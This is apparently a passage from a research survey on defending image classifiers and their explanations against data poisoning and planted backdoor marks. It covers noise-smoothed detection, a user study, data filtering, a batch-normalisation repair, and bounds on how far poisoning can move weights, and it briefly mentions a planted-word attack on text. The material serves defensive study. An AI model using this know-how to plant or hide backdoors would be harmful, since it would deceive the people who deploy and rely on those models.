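A heatmap of an unmarked image can't be expected to reveal a backdoor, because the image doesn't contain the mark. To look for marks another way, Sun and colleagues added random noise to a finished classifier's input, removed the noise with a separate network, and used the class that the classifier predicted most often. They then searched for large changes to an image that would alter this smoothed prediction. The altered images often contained patches of colour that resembled the planted mark.

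In a small study, 15 people with basic knowledge of machine learning, divided into three groups of five, judged whether classifiers were poisoned.

| What participants examined | Correct judgments (%) |
|---|---|
| Altered images from the smoothed classifier | 89 |
| Altered images from the original classifier | 68 |
| Heatmaps of unmarked images | 52 |

Smoothing alone was not enough, as the researchers saw no obvious pattern without the network that removes the noise. They also saw no clear patches of colour when the mark was black and white and the photographs showed pandas. The method applies only to marks that cover a patch of the image, not to those that warp or filter the whole picture.

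The smoothing happens after training, so the study is not evidence that a smoothness penalty would expose marks. The search also covered distances of 20 or more, which matches the size of the marks, but most smoothness penalties act only very close to the training examples.

### Filtering the data and repairing the model

Filtering works only if the corrupted records look different from the others. The poisoned images of Tao and colleagues had correct labels, so a check for wrong labels would find nothing. When 20 per cent of their images were clean, even a perfect filter would have lowered accuracy under attack. Training on the clean images alone gave 38.0 per cent, compared with 43.7 per cent when the poisoned images stayed in. The poisoned images still contained useful information, and removing them left too little data. A filter that deletes suspicious words left the planted-word attack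 of Kong and colleagues with a success rate between 93 and 100 per cent.

Kadir and colleagues repair the finished model instead. Many image networks contain batch normalisation, which uses averages and learned parameters from training. The researchers compared 36 attacked networks with their originals and concluded that these learned parameters contribute to the planted behaviour. Their repair, which needs no retraining, discards these parameters and rescales each channel of a layer using only the images that the network is currently processing. They report that it cut the attacks' success rate by about 99 per cent and the error in the explanations by about 91 per cent.

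The repair can make explanations unstable. If the network processes several images together, each image's explanation depends on the others in the group, so the same photograph can receive different explanations. An attacker could also plant the behaviour in a network to which the repair does not apply, since Kadir and colleagues show that networks without batch normalisation, or without its learned parameters, are also vulnerable.

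### Limiting how far poisoning can move the weights

Wicker and colleagues' guarantee against weight changes could be the basis for a more general defence. If we could prove that poisoning moves each weight W by no more than D, we could apply their method to the range [W − D, W + D]. This would limit how much the delivered model's explanation could differ from that of a model trained on clean data.

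Such a guarantee would also cover visible marks, because it compares two models at the same input and so doesn't depend on the distance between the marked and unmarked images. It would have to assume that training followed the stated procedure, so it wouldn't cover an attacker who controls training.

A limit on D has to follow the training step by step. Suppose the program caps each record's contribution to an update at length C, and at most k of the B records in each batch are false. Replacing k records then changes the average contribution by at most 2Ck/B. The altered weights also change what the honest records contribute in later steps, at a rate of at most h. If η is the learning rate and Dₜ is the largest possible distance between the two sets of weights after t steps, then

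Dₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 + ηh) Dₜ + 2ηCk/B.

With η = 0.01, C = 1 and one false record in every batch of 100, each step adds 0.0002. If h is zero, the total after 1,000 steps is 0.2. If h is 1, the formula gives about 419, which is useless because the cap on contributions already keeps the two sets of weights within 20 of each other. The bound assumes that every small difference grows as fast as possible at every step, which is unlikely in real training.

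The certificates, by contrast, need very small ranges. For a weight of 0.1, the 2.5 per cent that Wicker and colleagues tested is 0.0025, and the false records could move the weight that far in 13 steps even with h at zero. The range would also have to be absolute instead of proportional, because poisoned training can easily move a weight away from zero. Wider ranges loosen the calculated limits on the explanation in every layer.

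The certificates would also still apply only to certain types and sizes of network. Tight limits on the weights may not be enough either. Kadir and colleagues warn that even a negligible change in the batch-normalisation parameters can be enough to carry out an attack.
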